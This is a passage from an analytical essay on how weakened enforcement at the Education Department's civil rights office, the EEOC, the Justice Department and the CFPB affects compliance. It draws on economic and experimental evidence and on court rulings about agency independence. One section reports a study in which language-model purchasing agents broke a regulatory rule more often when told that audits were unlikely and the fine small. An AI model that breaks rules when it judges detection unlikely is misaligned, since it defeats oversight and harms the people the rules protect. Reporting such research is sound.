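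Dismissal rates were already high before the cuts. The office dismissed 49% of the complaints it resolved in the 2010–11 school year and 81% in 2019–20, during Donald Trump's first term. The 2025 rate of 90% means that the share of complaints ending in any other way fell by about half from 2019–20, from 19% to 10%. The older rates come from a GAO study of school bullying and may not count exactly the same complaints. GAO gave no rate for the years just before the cuts, which would have been the best comparison. In an interview for *Ed. Dept. Paid Civil Rights Staffers Up to $38 Million* (Klein, 2026), Jackie Gharapour Wernz, a lawyer who worked in the office under Barack Obama and Trump, called the 2025 rate "a lot higher than what would be typical."

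Some critics made the figure sound worse than it is. The Senate HELP Committee's *Justice Denied* (2026), a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff, claims that the office dismissed roughly 90% of students' complaints "without review". But the 90% covers only the complaints that the office resolved, and more than 2,000 others were still pending. Staff are also supposed to evaluate a complaint before dismissing it.

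The same report's count of resolution agreements is better evidence of decline. In these agreements, a school makes a binding promise to fix a problem and the office monitors whether it does. The office reached 112 agreements in 2025, down from 507 in 2024. It averaged 818 a year during Trump's first term, even though it dismissed most complaints then too. Agreements had already become less common under Joe Biden, but the drop in 2025 was much steeper.

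The Senate staff found no agreements in 2025 over sexual harassment, sexual violence or racial harassment. Turner (2026), in *The Education Department’s efforts to fire staff cost over $28 million*, counted two over racial harassment, so the number may depend on how cases are classified. Both counts are tiny compared with the 949 racial harassment cases the office had pending when Trump's second term began.

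Closing the regional branches explains only part of the decline. In the states that lost their branch, the number of agreements in 2025 equaled 0.5% of the cases pending in January. Elsewhere it was 1.6%, still far below the national rate of about 5% the year before. The surviving branches had taken on thousands of extra cases, which may have slowed their own work.

Two disability cases show what a working branch could do for a family. In October 2024 someone complained that a New Mexico school district was not providing the services in a student's special education plan. The office investigated, and in May 2025 the district agreed to reassess the student's needs. In Detroit, the office had helped the family of a seventh grader with memory loss after epileptic seizures win a promise of outside tutoring, but the district then stopped replying. The branch that handled Michigan cases had closed,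 so the family had nobody to turn to.

Older agreements have also gone unmonitored. A Pennsylvania district had promised to address a racially hostile environment, partly by surveying students. It reported that all its emails to the office since January 2025 had bounced. The office never approved the survey, so the district never ran it. The department has ended some other agreements outright, and according to ProPublica it often did so without announcing it.

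### A slower office with fewer complaints

In fiscal 2022 the office resolved 79% of new complaints within 180 days. That share fell to 70% in early fiscal 2024, 62% in 2025 and 55% in the last quarter of 2025. The office was already slowing down before the layoffs, but it slowed faster afterwards. About 20,000 students were waiting for news of their complaints, according to the San Antonio Observer. Officials partly blamed the backlog they had inherited, which was almost 12,000 cases in January 2025, but keeping investigators on paid leave would not have helped to clear it.

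A surge in new complaints is a less likely cause. The Senate report says the office received an "expected record" of 23,879 in fiscal 2025, but that figure was a forecast from an earlier budget request. GAO's count works out to about 17,000 complaints a year, well below the 22,687 that the Department of Education recorded for the last full fiscal year under Biden. The true annual figure could be higher, since GAO's period included the summer holidays. But *School Civil Rights Complaints From Students Of Color Drop Amid Trump Cuts* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) also reports that complaints fell in 2025.

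The most recent data come from records that ProPublica sued to obtain, because the Education Department's civil rights office had stopped updating its public list of investigations. *Trump's Education Department Scaled Back Investigations Into Discrimination and Sexual Assault* (Smith Richards and Cohen, 2026) reports that the office opened about 100 investigations a month between the inauguration and July 2026, compared with 310 a month in 2024. The office received more than 200 complaints about how schools had handled sexual violence, investigated 29 of them, and found a school district at fault in one case. In the past, it usually opened at least 60 such investigations a year.

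### The EEOC kept suing

For most of 2025 the EEOC had too few members to vote. It has five seats and needs three filled for a quorum, but Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners in January, which left two members. Staff could still accept workers' charges and file many kinds of lawsuit, but the commission could not formally change its rules or guidance until the Senate confirmed a third member in October. A year later it still had only three members, according to *The EEOC in the second Trump term* (Lord, 2026), so it would lose its quorum again if one of them left.

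The number of lawsuits fell much less at the EEOC than at the CFPB. The EEOC filed about 97 discrimination suits in fiscal 2026, according to a preliminary count by Littler (2026), a law firm that represents employers. It filed a similar number in 2025, 111 in 2024, 143 in 2023 and 91 in 2022, so the 2026 total is low but not unusual.

The mix of cases has changed more than the total. New suits over religious discrimination rose by about 50% in fiscal 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Making Good On Promise To Combat Religious Bias*. Much of the rest of the year's docket concerned pregnancy and employers' duty to accommodate disabilities. Such a case can depend on how an employer treated a single worker. The EEOC has been less interested in systemic discrimination, which affects many workers at once.

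### Two prison officers and a pause nobody announced

Deanna Chelette and Alexzandria Boyd, correctional officers at a federal prison in Louisiana, brought a complaint on behalf of female workers there. They alleged that managers had failed to stop widespread sexual harassment by inmates, including rape threats and unwanted touching. Federal employees take such complaints to the EEOC's own administrative judges, and theirs had been certified as a class case, an important step.

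On December 10, 2025, a judge told two women that their case was on hold, with a notice that the hold applied to "all class cases in the federal sector". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had announced no such policy and gave no reason, although regulations require it to handle these cases "promptly" (Wagner, 2026, *AFGE sues over EEOC's apparent shutdown of class action cases against agencies*). The women and their union sued the EEOC on July 28, 2026 (Olson, 2026, *Lawsuit claims US civil rights agency has halted all federal-sector class complaints*).

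Thirteen days later, a different EEOC judge scheduled further proceedings. The agency then told the court that the first judge had sent the notice by mistake and that it was an "isolated incident". That is hard to believe. *US civil rights agency denies issuing order halting all federal class discrimination* (Olson, 2026) reports that the women's lawyers knew of at least five other class complaints that had stalled for months, including cases against the FBI and the Defense Department. Judges restarted two of those on the same day as the prison case.

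The lawsuit restarted the case but didn't settle whether the prison had broken the law. Bringing the suit also took a union and experienced lawyers. A federal worker with neither might have believed the notice and waited indefinitely.

That August, the EEOC's commissioners voted two to one in favor of rule changes that would abolish class complaints for federal workers and make it harder for those workers to get a hearing. The chair, Andrea Lucas, said the changes would make the process "faster, fairer, and more straightforward". Unlike the December halt, these changes were public, so opponents could prepare a challenge.

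### Half the lawyers at the Justice Department

The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division has had the sharpest official cut in lawyers, according to figures in the department's *FY 2027 Budget Request At A Glance*. The figures are for authorized posts, some of which may be vacant.

| Fiscal year | Funding | All posts | Attorneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $182 million | 734 | 466 |
| 2025 | $166 million | 626 | 386 |
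| 2026 | $108 million | 353 | 193 |
| 2027 (requested) | $165 million | 639 | 403 |

The 2026 figure for attorneys is exactly half the 2025 figure, so it looks more like a budget calculation than a headcount. The press reported in May 2025 that about 250 attorneys, around 70% of the division's total, had already left since the inauguration. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads the division, had said she was comfortable with people leaving if they didn't want to do the work the new administration required.

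The division also dropped cases its lawyers had spent years building. In February 2025 it abandoned four lawsuits over hiring tests at police and fire departments in North Carolina, Georgia, Maryland and Indiana. It had alleged that the tests screened out Black applicants, and in some cases women, without showing who would do the job well. Attorney General Pam Bondi said communities deserved officers and firefighters chosen for their skill, not to meet diversity quotas. In May the division withdrew from agreements to put the Minneapolis and Louisville police under court-supervised reform. Dhillon argued that such agreements take control of the police away from local officials.

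The administration now wants to rebuild the division. Its 2027 request would add 286 posts, and the Justice Department's *Summary of Requirements* describes 263 of them as an adjustment "to restore the Civil Rights enforcement". If Congress agrees, the division will have more attorney posts than in 2025. But it will have to fill them mostly with new people, who will probably be more sympathetic to its new priorities than those who left.

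### Closing cases and repealing rules

In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, which does not depend on intent. He argued in the order that the threat of liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, which he called unconstitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia had raised a similar doubt in 2009. But in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

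Agencies have carried out the order in two legally distinct ways. The EEOC stopped enforcing a rule that only Congress can change. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has expressly barred employers from using a test or other practice that excludes more of one group, such as a racial group, unless the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. In September 2025, the EEOC told its field offices to close any charge based solely on such disparate impact by the end of the month and to give the workers notices of their right to sue.

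Those workers still have the same legal right, but they have lost an investigator who could demand an employer's records, including any from an automated hiring tool. Private suits also have limits.

In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its decades-old regulations against practices with discriminatory effects. It had issued them under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. The department concluded that the regulations went beyond the statute, which it reads as banning only intentional discrimination. It published its reasons with the repeal but didn't invite comments first. Private individuals had been unable to enforce these regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, so no one can now enforce them against recipients of the department's money.

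The repeal does more lasting damage to the protection than the EEOC's instruction does, because a future Justice Department would have to write a new rule and defend it in court, while a future EEOC could reverse the instruction with another memo. But the instruction is harder to justify because it sets aside a duty that Congress wrote into the statute. Price's objection to exempting a whole category of offenders applies closely to the instruction, unless the administration is right about the Constitution.

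Since 1968 the Education Department has collected data from public schools on matters such as discipline, and most of it is now broken down by race, sex and disability. The data can show, for example, that a district suspends Black students far more often than white ones. In July 2026, *Federal civil rights data holds schools accountable* (Mehta, 2026) reported that the latest release was six months late. Until it appears, parents and advocates will find it harder to spot such patterns, whether or not the government wants to pursue them.

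### New priorities

Officials describe these changes as a return to what the law says. In an email quoted by Education Week (2025), the Education Department said its civil rights office was "enforcing the law as written, not expanding the law to fit a political ideology." Many of the investigations the office announced were about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, and it often opened them without waiting for a complaint. It has also investigated allegations of bias against white students and men, and schools that let transgender girls compete on girls' teams. It told investigators to prioritize a backlog of antisemitism cases.

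At the EEOC, Lucas wants to root out "unlawful DEI-motivated race and sex discrimination" and protect Americans from employers that prefer foreign workers. She calls her approach "even-handed" and "colorblind". The agency has also dropped cases it had brought on behalf of transgender workers. The Civil Rights Division's 2027 request includes 23 posts beyond those that would restore earlier staffing, all for gun rights and eliminating illegal DEI programs. The division still lists fair lending and fair housing among its goals.

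Much of this is legal. Civil-rights statutes protect white people and men too, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court held unanimously that a worker from a majority group need not meet a higher standard of proof than other workers. Jewish students who faced harassment had good reason to want faster investigations. An administration that put these cases first and handled other cases more slowly would be setting priorities, as its predecessors did.

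The Office for Civil Rights has less freedom than most enforcers to choose its cases. Its regulations call for "a prompt investigation" whenever information indicates that a school may have broken the law. Yet ProPublica found that in one period after the 2025 inauguration, the office received more than 500 complaints of racial harassment but opened only 14 investigations into the harassment of Black students. Some of those complaints may have been weak, but it is unlikely that almost all were.

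The loss of staff has also held back the administration's own priorities. Wernz expected a wave of investigations after schools and colleges punished teachers for comments about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, but none came. In 2025 the office reached no resolution agreements through its normal process in the 141 pending cases of national-origin discrimination involving religion, the category that covers much antisemitism. The administration made deals with at least six universities through a separate task force on antisemitism. A task force can pressure a few prominent universities, but it is a poor substitute for regional investigators when a student at an ordinary school needs help.

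Victims may also be adjusting to the new priorities. Columbus' BIN 1230 reported that complaints from students of color fell in 2025 while claims of discrimination against white students rose. The drop seems more likely to have happened because some families stopped expecting an answer than because schools started treating students of color better.

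## How far compliance depends on inspections and penalties

Some companies obey the law only because they fear getting caught, and they will stop when the examiners stop coming. Others would obey anyway, so examining them less saves money without harming their customers. Much of the disagreement over the 2025 cuts is about how common each kind is. Economists have a simple model of the decision to comply, and researchers have tested parts of it on employers, factories and taxpayers.

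### The arithmetic of getting caught

The model comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from their other options. Under this assumption, a company that cares only about money and is indifferent to risk obeys when the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the cost of getting caught, exceeds the gain from the violation.

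Suppose a lender could save $100,000 a year by ignoring its customers' disputes, but would owe $400,000 in refunds and penalties if a regulator found out. With a 30% chance of getting caught, its expected cost is $120,000, so it obeys. If the regulator halves its examinations and the chance falls to 15%, the expected cost falls to $60,000, and ignoring disputes becomes profitable.

If a lender obeys the law only when its chance of getting caught is above 25%, cutting that chance from 90% to 45% would not change its behavior. Neither would a cut from 15% to 7.5%, because the lender would already be breaking the law. The same percentage cut in examinations can therefore do great harm or none, depending on how close companies were to the point where they stop complying.

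Customers may also be able to sue. If a violation carries a one-in-ten chance each year of a suit that costs the lender $500,000, whatever the regulator does, the expected cost of violating rises from $60,000 to $110,000, and the lender keeps obeying after the cut. Even without lawsuits, reputation can have the same effect. If news of a violation would cost the lender $300,000 in lost business, getting caught would cost $700,000 in total, and a 15% chance of being caught would make the expected cost $105,000. But reputation only matters if somebody discovers the violation. If the regulator halved its examinations again, the expected cost would drop to $52,500.

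Becker did not claim that everyone calculates like this. His formula includes a person's willingness to break the law, and he wrote that a higher risk of punishment might reduce offenses "perhaps substantially, perhaps negligibly". He also reported that, in early studies of seven serious crimes, the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the severity of the punishment. If companies respond the same way, doubling the fines would not make up for halving the inspections.

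### Employers who underpay

In *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK*, Stansbury (2024) examined about 161,000 federal cases since 2005 in which American employers owed back pay. The Labor Department added a civil penalty in only 6.5% of them, and the penalty exceeded the unpaid wages in only 1.4%. An employer who gets caught therefore often pays little more than it saved. Stansbury calculated that a typical firm would have to expect a 47% to 83% chance of federal detection for compliance to make financial sense. The actual chance is far lower. One estimate for fast food, cited by Galvin, Shepherd and colleagues (2025) in *Powers and Practices in Labor Standards Enforcement*, gave an offending firm a 1.4% chance of a federal investigation in any year.

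Most low-wage employers don't cheat, although those figures imply that almost all of them would. About 17% of low-wage workers suffer a minimum wage violation each year, according to the Institute for Policy Research's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026). Conscience can't explain all of the difference, because some employers would have to pay the minimum anyway to attract staff. In some trades, the model's prediction is close to accurate. Stansbury cites random inspections that found wage violations at 40% of fast-food workplaces and 85% of garment workplaces.

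Larger penalties seem to help if employers can't escape them. The political scientist Daniel Galvin studied state laws against underpayment in *Deterring "Wage Theft"* (Galvin, 2016). In The Monkey Cage's *How to get paid what you're owed in three easy steps* (2015), he explained that mandatory treble damages were the only kind of reform associated with a significant fall in violations. These damages give a worker three times the missing pay, and judges and agencies can't award less. In Becker's model, an employer facing treble damages should obey once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three. Few employers face odds that high, so those who responded probably overestimated the risk or had other reasons to obey.

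In Ohio, such a gain quickly disappeared. Voters put treble damages into the state constitution in 2006, and violations dropped steeply. The governor, Ted Strickland, then told state agencies to waive penalties for first-time violators to attract business. Galvin and colleagues report that violations promptly returned to their earlier level, although the constitution hadn't changed and the state still had its investigators. This is only one state, and the recession that began around the same time may have contributed, since employers short of cash have more to gain from underpaying workers.

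A broader comparison also links enforcement to compliance. Galvin and his colleagues scored each state's wage laws, surveyed state labor departments about how they enforced them, and estimated violations from the wages that workers reported in a large federal survey. Among states with strong laws, the predicted chance that a worker was underpaid was 5.6% where the agency did little and 3.4% where it enforced the law actively. Neither strong laws nor active enforcement made a measurable difference without the other. The comparison can't prove that enforcement reduced violations, because states that enforce their wage laws may differ from the others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

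The number of investigators mattered much less than how agencies used their powers. This weakens the case for measuring protection by headcount and gives some support to officials who say a smaller agency can do the job. But an agency can have too few investigators. Missouri cut its wage investigators from 14 to two, which, according to Galvin and colleagues, made it infeasible to look for violations without waiting for complaints.

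### What an inspection changes

Random selection gives better evidence of cause, because inspected and uninspected workplaces should otherwise be alike. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors picked at random with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that they didn't pick. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to sales, employment or the firms' survival.

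Between 2001 and 2010, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. In a study of 13,251 of these workplaces, an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that paid for the research. The result just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

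The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger effect of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The earlier estimate was conservative because it did not adjust for OSHA inspecting about a quarter of the losing workplaces within three years anyway. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so even at the lower estimate of 0.8 serious injuries prevented per inspection, OSHA spent about $4,250 per injury prevented.

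These experiments measure the effect of one more inspection on the workplace that receives it. They cannot measure the effect of the threat of inspection, because the uninspected workplaces also knew that OSHA might come next year. Abolishing inspections would remove that threat for everyone, so the effect could be much larger than 9%. The experiments also do not show how much of the improvement came from fear, because an inspector may also help an employer by pointing out an unguarded machine the employer hadn't noticed.

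The 2023 study also offers the best support for the CFPB's claim that it can examine fewer companies if it chooses them better. Johnson and his colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to find the workplaces where a visit would do the most good. In principle, an agency could halve its inspections and lose little. But it would need good data and analysts, and it would have to send its remaining inspectors to the worst places. The CFPB's spring 2026 examinations found mostly minor problems, which doesn't suggest that it is choosing companies this well.

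Publicity can extend an inspection's effect to other employers. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about violators whose penalties exceeded a set amount. Workplaces just above the cutoff were much like those just below it, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, could isolate the effect of the publicity on other employers. A single press release improved their compliance as much as 210 extra inspections would have. The evidence suggests employers feared a costly reaction from their workers. The decline of unions and local newspapers may weaken the effect, according to the American Economic Association.

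Agencies still need inspectors to find violations worth publicizing in a press release. When an agency nearly stops bringing cases, as the CFPB has, other companies see far fewer cases that might worry them.

### When somebody else reports the facts

A study of Danish taxpayers shows that compliance with some rules depends little on audits. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 people who had filed tax returns. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half of them. The following year, people chosen at random from both halves received letters threatening an audit.

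People evaded tax on only 0.3% of the income that someone else, such as an employer or a bank, had reported to the government. They evaded tax on 37% of the income that they alone reported, according to an earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*. Because others reported 95% of all income, overall evasion was only about 2%. Audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income but had no effect on the rest.

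Danes evaded more than a third of the tax they could hide, so their high overall compliance came mostly from the reporting system. That system is itself a form of enforcement, because the government has to collect employers' reports, compare them with tax returns and punish employers who lie. This is much cheaper than sending auditors to every household, but it would stop working if nobody ran the computers that compare the records.

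### A pause in environmental enforcement

These studies examine what happens when enforcement is added or varied. The EPA instead relaxed enforcement on March 26, 2020, when it announced that it did not expect to penalize companies that missed routine monitoring and reporting duties because of COVID-19. It still expected companies to comply where they reasonably could and to document why when they could not, and it offered no leniency for intentional crimes. The policy lasted until the end of August.

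Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, compared counties with at least six sites on the federal register of toxic releases to counties with fewer. The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, reports that after the announcement, pollution rose 11.8% in the more industrial counties relative to the others, and links the extra pollution to 53% more COVID-19 cases. An intermediate version put the increase in cases at 39%. The EPA's administrator rejected that analysis (Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*).

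The estimate for COVID-19 cases changed too much between versions to deserve much weight. The pollution estimate was stable, but the policy began while much of the country was shutting down. If factories kept running while offices closed and commuters stayed at home, industrial counties would have looked more polluted relative to other counties even without the policy. Persico and Johnson adjusted for how far people were traveling, but that only partly addresses this problem.

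When the EPA temporarily suspended enforcement, few facilities claimed the exemption, but many failed to report, according to EDGI's *More Permission to Pollute*. The environmental monitoring group SkyTruth found that pollution reports also seem to have fallen during the suspension (*EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting*, 2022). Slower industrial activity could explain some of the drop. But if companies stop reporting when they face no penalty for it, official records can show less pollution even as the air gets worse.

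The same problem makes the 2025 cuts hard to study. Experiments on compliance take years, so the strongest evidence still comes from before the cuts, and some of the data researchers would use are getting worse. The *CFPB Fact Sheet* (2026) from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the new steps for filing a complaint will make it harder for the agency to spot emerging misconduct. If so, a fall in complaints would be poor evidence that companies were behaving better.

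The effect may also be slow to appear. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025), a theoretical paper, models a company that can't tell whether its inspector can still act. The longer the company goes without an audit, the more reason it has to doubt that the inspector can, and even an inspector who wants to enforce the law may then deter nobody. Companies supervised by the CFPB had less need to guess, because the agency announced it was halving its examinations. But they may still have waited to see whether courts or Congress would reverse the decision before changing how they treated customers.

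### Rules that hold without an inspector

A rule is most likely to survive weak enforcement if someone other than the violator can see the violation, has a reason to report it, and has somewhere to report it. The table applies this test to several protections. The last column is a judgment based on the studies above, not a measurement.

| Protection | Who would notice a violation without an inspector? | How well it should hold |
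|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | The tax agency, from the employer's report | Well, while the agency keeps comparing records |
| Access to one's own bank account | The customer, almost at once | Fairly well, if complaints or lawsuits work |
| Minimum wage for hourly workers | The worker, from a pay slip | Unevenly |
| Workplace safety | Workers, though sometimes only after an injury | Unevenly |
| Limits on factory emissions | Neighbors or public monitors, if there are any nearby | Poorly where nobody else measures |
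| Equal treatment in lending or hiring | Hardly anyone, without data on many applicants | Poorly |

Knowing about a violation is often not enough to get it remedied. Galvin and colleagues describe a survey of 4,387 low-wage workers in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles in which 20% had suffered a serious violation without complaining about it. Among those who had complained to their employer or tried to form a union, 43% reported illegal retaliation. Of the 27 state agencies with legal power to investigate retaliation, only seven said they did. Even workers who win may not be paid. In Texas, 80% of the wages ordered between 2010 and 2020 had not reached workers by 2022, according to the Institute for Policy Research.

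Active enforcement made no measurable difference for tipped workers or for those who don't earn an hourly wage. Their pay is especially hard to check because it depends on tips, hours or piecework that the employer may not record properly. If active agencies have trouble with these violations, inactive ones are unlikely to do better.

Reputation also matters more to some firms than others. Stansbury points out that it does little to restrain a firm that has no well-known brand or doesn't deal with the public. Such a firm can underpay its workers and undercut a competitor that has a name to protect. A bank with branches in every city may therefore keep obeying the law for a while after the examiners leave, but a debt collector has less reason to, because its customers never chose it.

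### From factories and taxes to lending and AI

The finding that companies and people respond to the risk of getting caught probably applies to lending too, but the 9% figure does not. It measures injuries, which also happen in workplaces that break no rules, so the change in violations may have been larger. In lending, an illegal fee is both the violation and the harm. Lenders' lawyers may urge caution, but they can also work out how little risk the company faces.

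The closest evidence is the mortgage study by Fuster and his colleagues, in which banks adjusted their lending to the strength of CFPB oversight. But most of those adjustments were lawful business decisions, so they don't show how many banks would break the law without supervision.

Discrimination is more like the Danes' self-reported income than their wages, because the lender or employer usually holds the only records that could expose it. That is a reason to expect inspections to matter more for discrimination than for factory safety, where an injured worker at least knows about the injury. It doesn't follow that the violation rate would be 37%, because hiding income always saves a taxpayer money, whereas a lender that turns away creditworthy borrowers because of their race loses their business.

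Rules on automated decisions are also hard to enforce because the people affected often can't tell that a system rejected them, or why. This has already been a problem for New York City's law on AI hiring tools. A requirement that a human review each decision is even harder to check from outside. An employee who approves 500 decisions an hour without reading them leaves much the same record as one who reads them, unless an examiner looks at the timestamps.

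AI agents may also make some of the choices that compliance officers make now. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested 12 language models as purchasing assistants for a simulated company. They told the models that state regulation required certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the researchers mentioned no penalty, ten models obeyed every time. When they added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven of the 12 obeyed less often. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%, while five models still obeyed every time.

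In Becker's model, adding a penalty can never make a violation more attractive. But the fine here only equaled the saving from a violation, and stating it seems to have turned a command into a price. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to an experiment at daycare centers, where introducing a fine for late pickups led more parents to arrive late. A token penalty with little enforcement could therefore produce less compliance than a rule with no stated penalty. The result comes from a simulation using mostly open-weight models, which companies can run themselves, so the strongest systems of late 2026 may behave differently.

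It is encouraging that five models always followed the rule, even without an inspector, and that the rule appeared in the models' stated reasoning in 96% of the more than 6,000 violations across all the experiments. Few human managers leave such a record. An examiner with access to it could find violations easily, but someone needs the legal power to demand the logs and the staff to read them.

AI can also change how much a company gains by breaking a rule. Suppose the lender in the earlier example must have people review its disputes. Dropping the reviewers would once have saved it $100,000, but with better software it would save $200,000. If getting caught still costs $400,000, the chance of getting caught must now exceed 50%, rather than 25%, to make breaking the rule unprofitable. The 30% chance that used to deter the lender is no longer enough, even though the agency still has all its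 examiners.

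## Whether a law can lock in its own enforcement

If companies obey a law partly because they expect to get caught if they don't, a legislature that wants the law to last has to protect the agency that enforces it too. Congress has given some agencies their own income, shielded some of their leaders from dismissal and limited the president's power to withhold money. In rare cases, judges have also ordered an agency to do its job. None of this fully entrenches a protection, because a later Congress can amend any ordinary statute. But a measure that slows a hostile administration by two or three years may keep an agency working until the next election.

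The CFPB is the best test, since its designers wanted an agency that opponents would find hard to weaken.

### A budget outside the yearly spending bills

Most agencies need Congress to approve their money every year, so opponents on the committees that set their budgets can shrink them without changing the laws they enforce. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, which earns interest on its large bond holdings. The CFPB's director decides how much the agency reasonably needs, up to a cap, and the Fed must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings". Lenders argued that this arrangement violated Congress's constitutional control over spending, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in 2024.

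The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funding from the Federal Reserve instead of annual congressional appropriations. This arrangement made the agency less dependent on congressional committees but more dependent on its own director, whom the president appoints. In early 2018, acting director Mick Mulvaney requested no money from the Fed for one quarter and ran the agency on its savings. Acting director Russell Vought did the same in February 2025.

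Congress could also lower the cap, which turned out to be easier than repealing the laws the CFPB enforces. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a budget procedure called reconciliation needs only a simple majority. Republicans used it in July 2025 to cut the cap by 46%, after the Senate's rules blocked an earlier version that would have lowered it to zero. They could not have used reconciliation to repeal the ban on unfair lending practices.

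The administration then tried to stop the remaining payments. In November 2025 the Justice Department advised that the Fed had no "combined earnings" to transfer. The department read "earnings" as profit, and since 2022 the Fed had generally paid out more in interest than it took in. If "earnings" means revenue, the Fed had ample earnings. The Fed had also kept funding the CFPB through three years of losses, which suggests that neither agency had read the law as the department did. Vought refused to request more money, American Banker reported in *With CFPB nominee lapse, Vought continues as acting director*.

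On December 30, 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson, who was already hearing a suit over layoffs at the CFPB, ruled that "earnings" meant revenue and that the Fed's losses did not justify stopping its payments to the bureau. Vought requested funding the following month. In September 2026, another federal judge found the attempt to halt funding unlawful and unconstitutional. Two other judges had already issued similar decisions, according to Berry's *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026).

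In its 2026 layoff plan, the CFPB called the layoffs "essential" to a sustainable budget under the new, lower cap, but it also attributed them to its leaders' "discretionary priorities". In July the agency's chief financial officer told Jackson that it could pay its current staff indefinitely if its spending grew no faster than a standard index of labor costs, Banking Dive reported. The plan would keep only about half of that staff. The cap is therefore a weak reason for layoffs, but it is an obstacle to rebuilding because the agency probably couldn't afford as many employees under it as it had in January 2025.

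### Leaders the president could not fire

In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner whose views he disliked. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his estate sued for his lost salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the restriction, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial rather than executive. Congress later gave similar protection to the leaders of dozens of agencies.

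Donald Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He wrote to them that keeping them would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). His letters contained no accusation of neglect or malfeasance. A trial judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case. On June 29, 2026, it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

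Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who must be free to fire them. The Constitution doesn't mention removal, so Roberts relied on its structure and on the First Congress's 1789 debate over who could dismiss the heads of the first departments. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in the name of the United States, and the majority counted all three as executive powers. Roberts called the 1935 decision "a result in search of a rationale" (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

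Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, pointed to a tradition of independent commissions going back to 1887. She argued that the founders had disagreed about removal, which made the majority's certainty hard to justify. She also asked what would happen to lower officials and civil servants who exercise some executive power. That question may matter more for enforcement capacity than the fate of commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling may affect job protection in the civil service, which includes the examiners and lawyers who carry out enforcement.

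The Court kept an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it voted 5–4 against letting Trump immediately remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom an administration official had accused of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The majority held that the Fed probably does not exercise executive power and stressed the country's tradition of keeping central banking away from politics. The ruling is provisional. Trump may try again if he gives Cook notice and a chance to respond, and the lower courts have yet to decide whether the accusation would justify removing her.

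Few other enforcement agencies could claim the same tradition. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is formally part of the Federal Reserve System, yet the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that presidents can fire its director at will. Moving another regulator into the Fed would therefore be unlikely to protect its leaders from being fired.

It is harder to say how much enforcement has been lost with these protections. FTC commissioners had them throughout the decades when the agency almost stopped enforcing the Robinson-Patman Act, and the agency has continued to sue large companies since the firings. Job security lets officials follow their own judgment, and sometimes they decide that a law isn't worth enforcing. Job security probably matters most when a violator has allies in the White House. DLA Piper also expects enforcement priorities to change more from one administration to the next.

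Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts, according to the Congressional Research Service. Either rule would stop a president's allies from using an agency aggressively, but neither would hinder a president who wants it to do nothing. The quorum rule kept the EEOC from formally rewriting its guidance while it lacked a quorum in 2025, but didn't keep it from closing workers' cases. A supermajority rule would do more for enforcement if it applied to decisions to stop enforcing, such as dropping a lawsuit with prejudice, though the Court might see that as another limit on presidential control.

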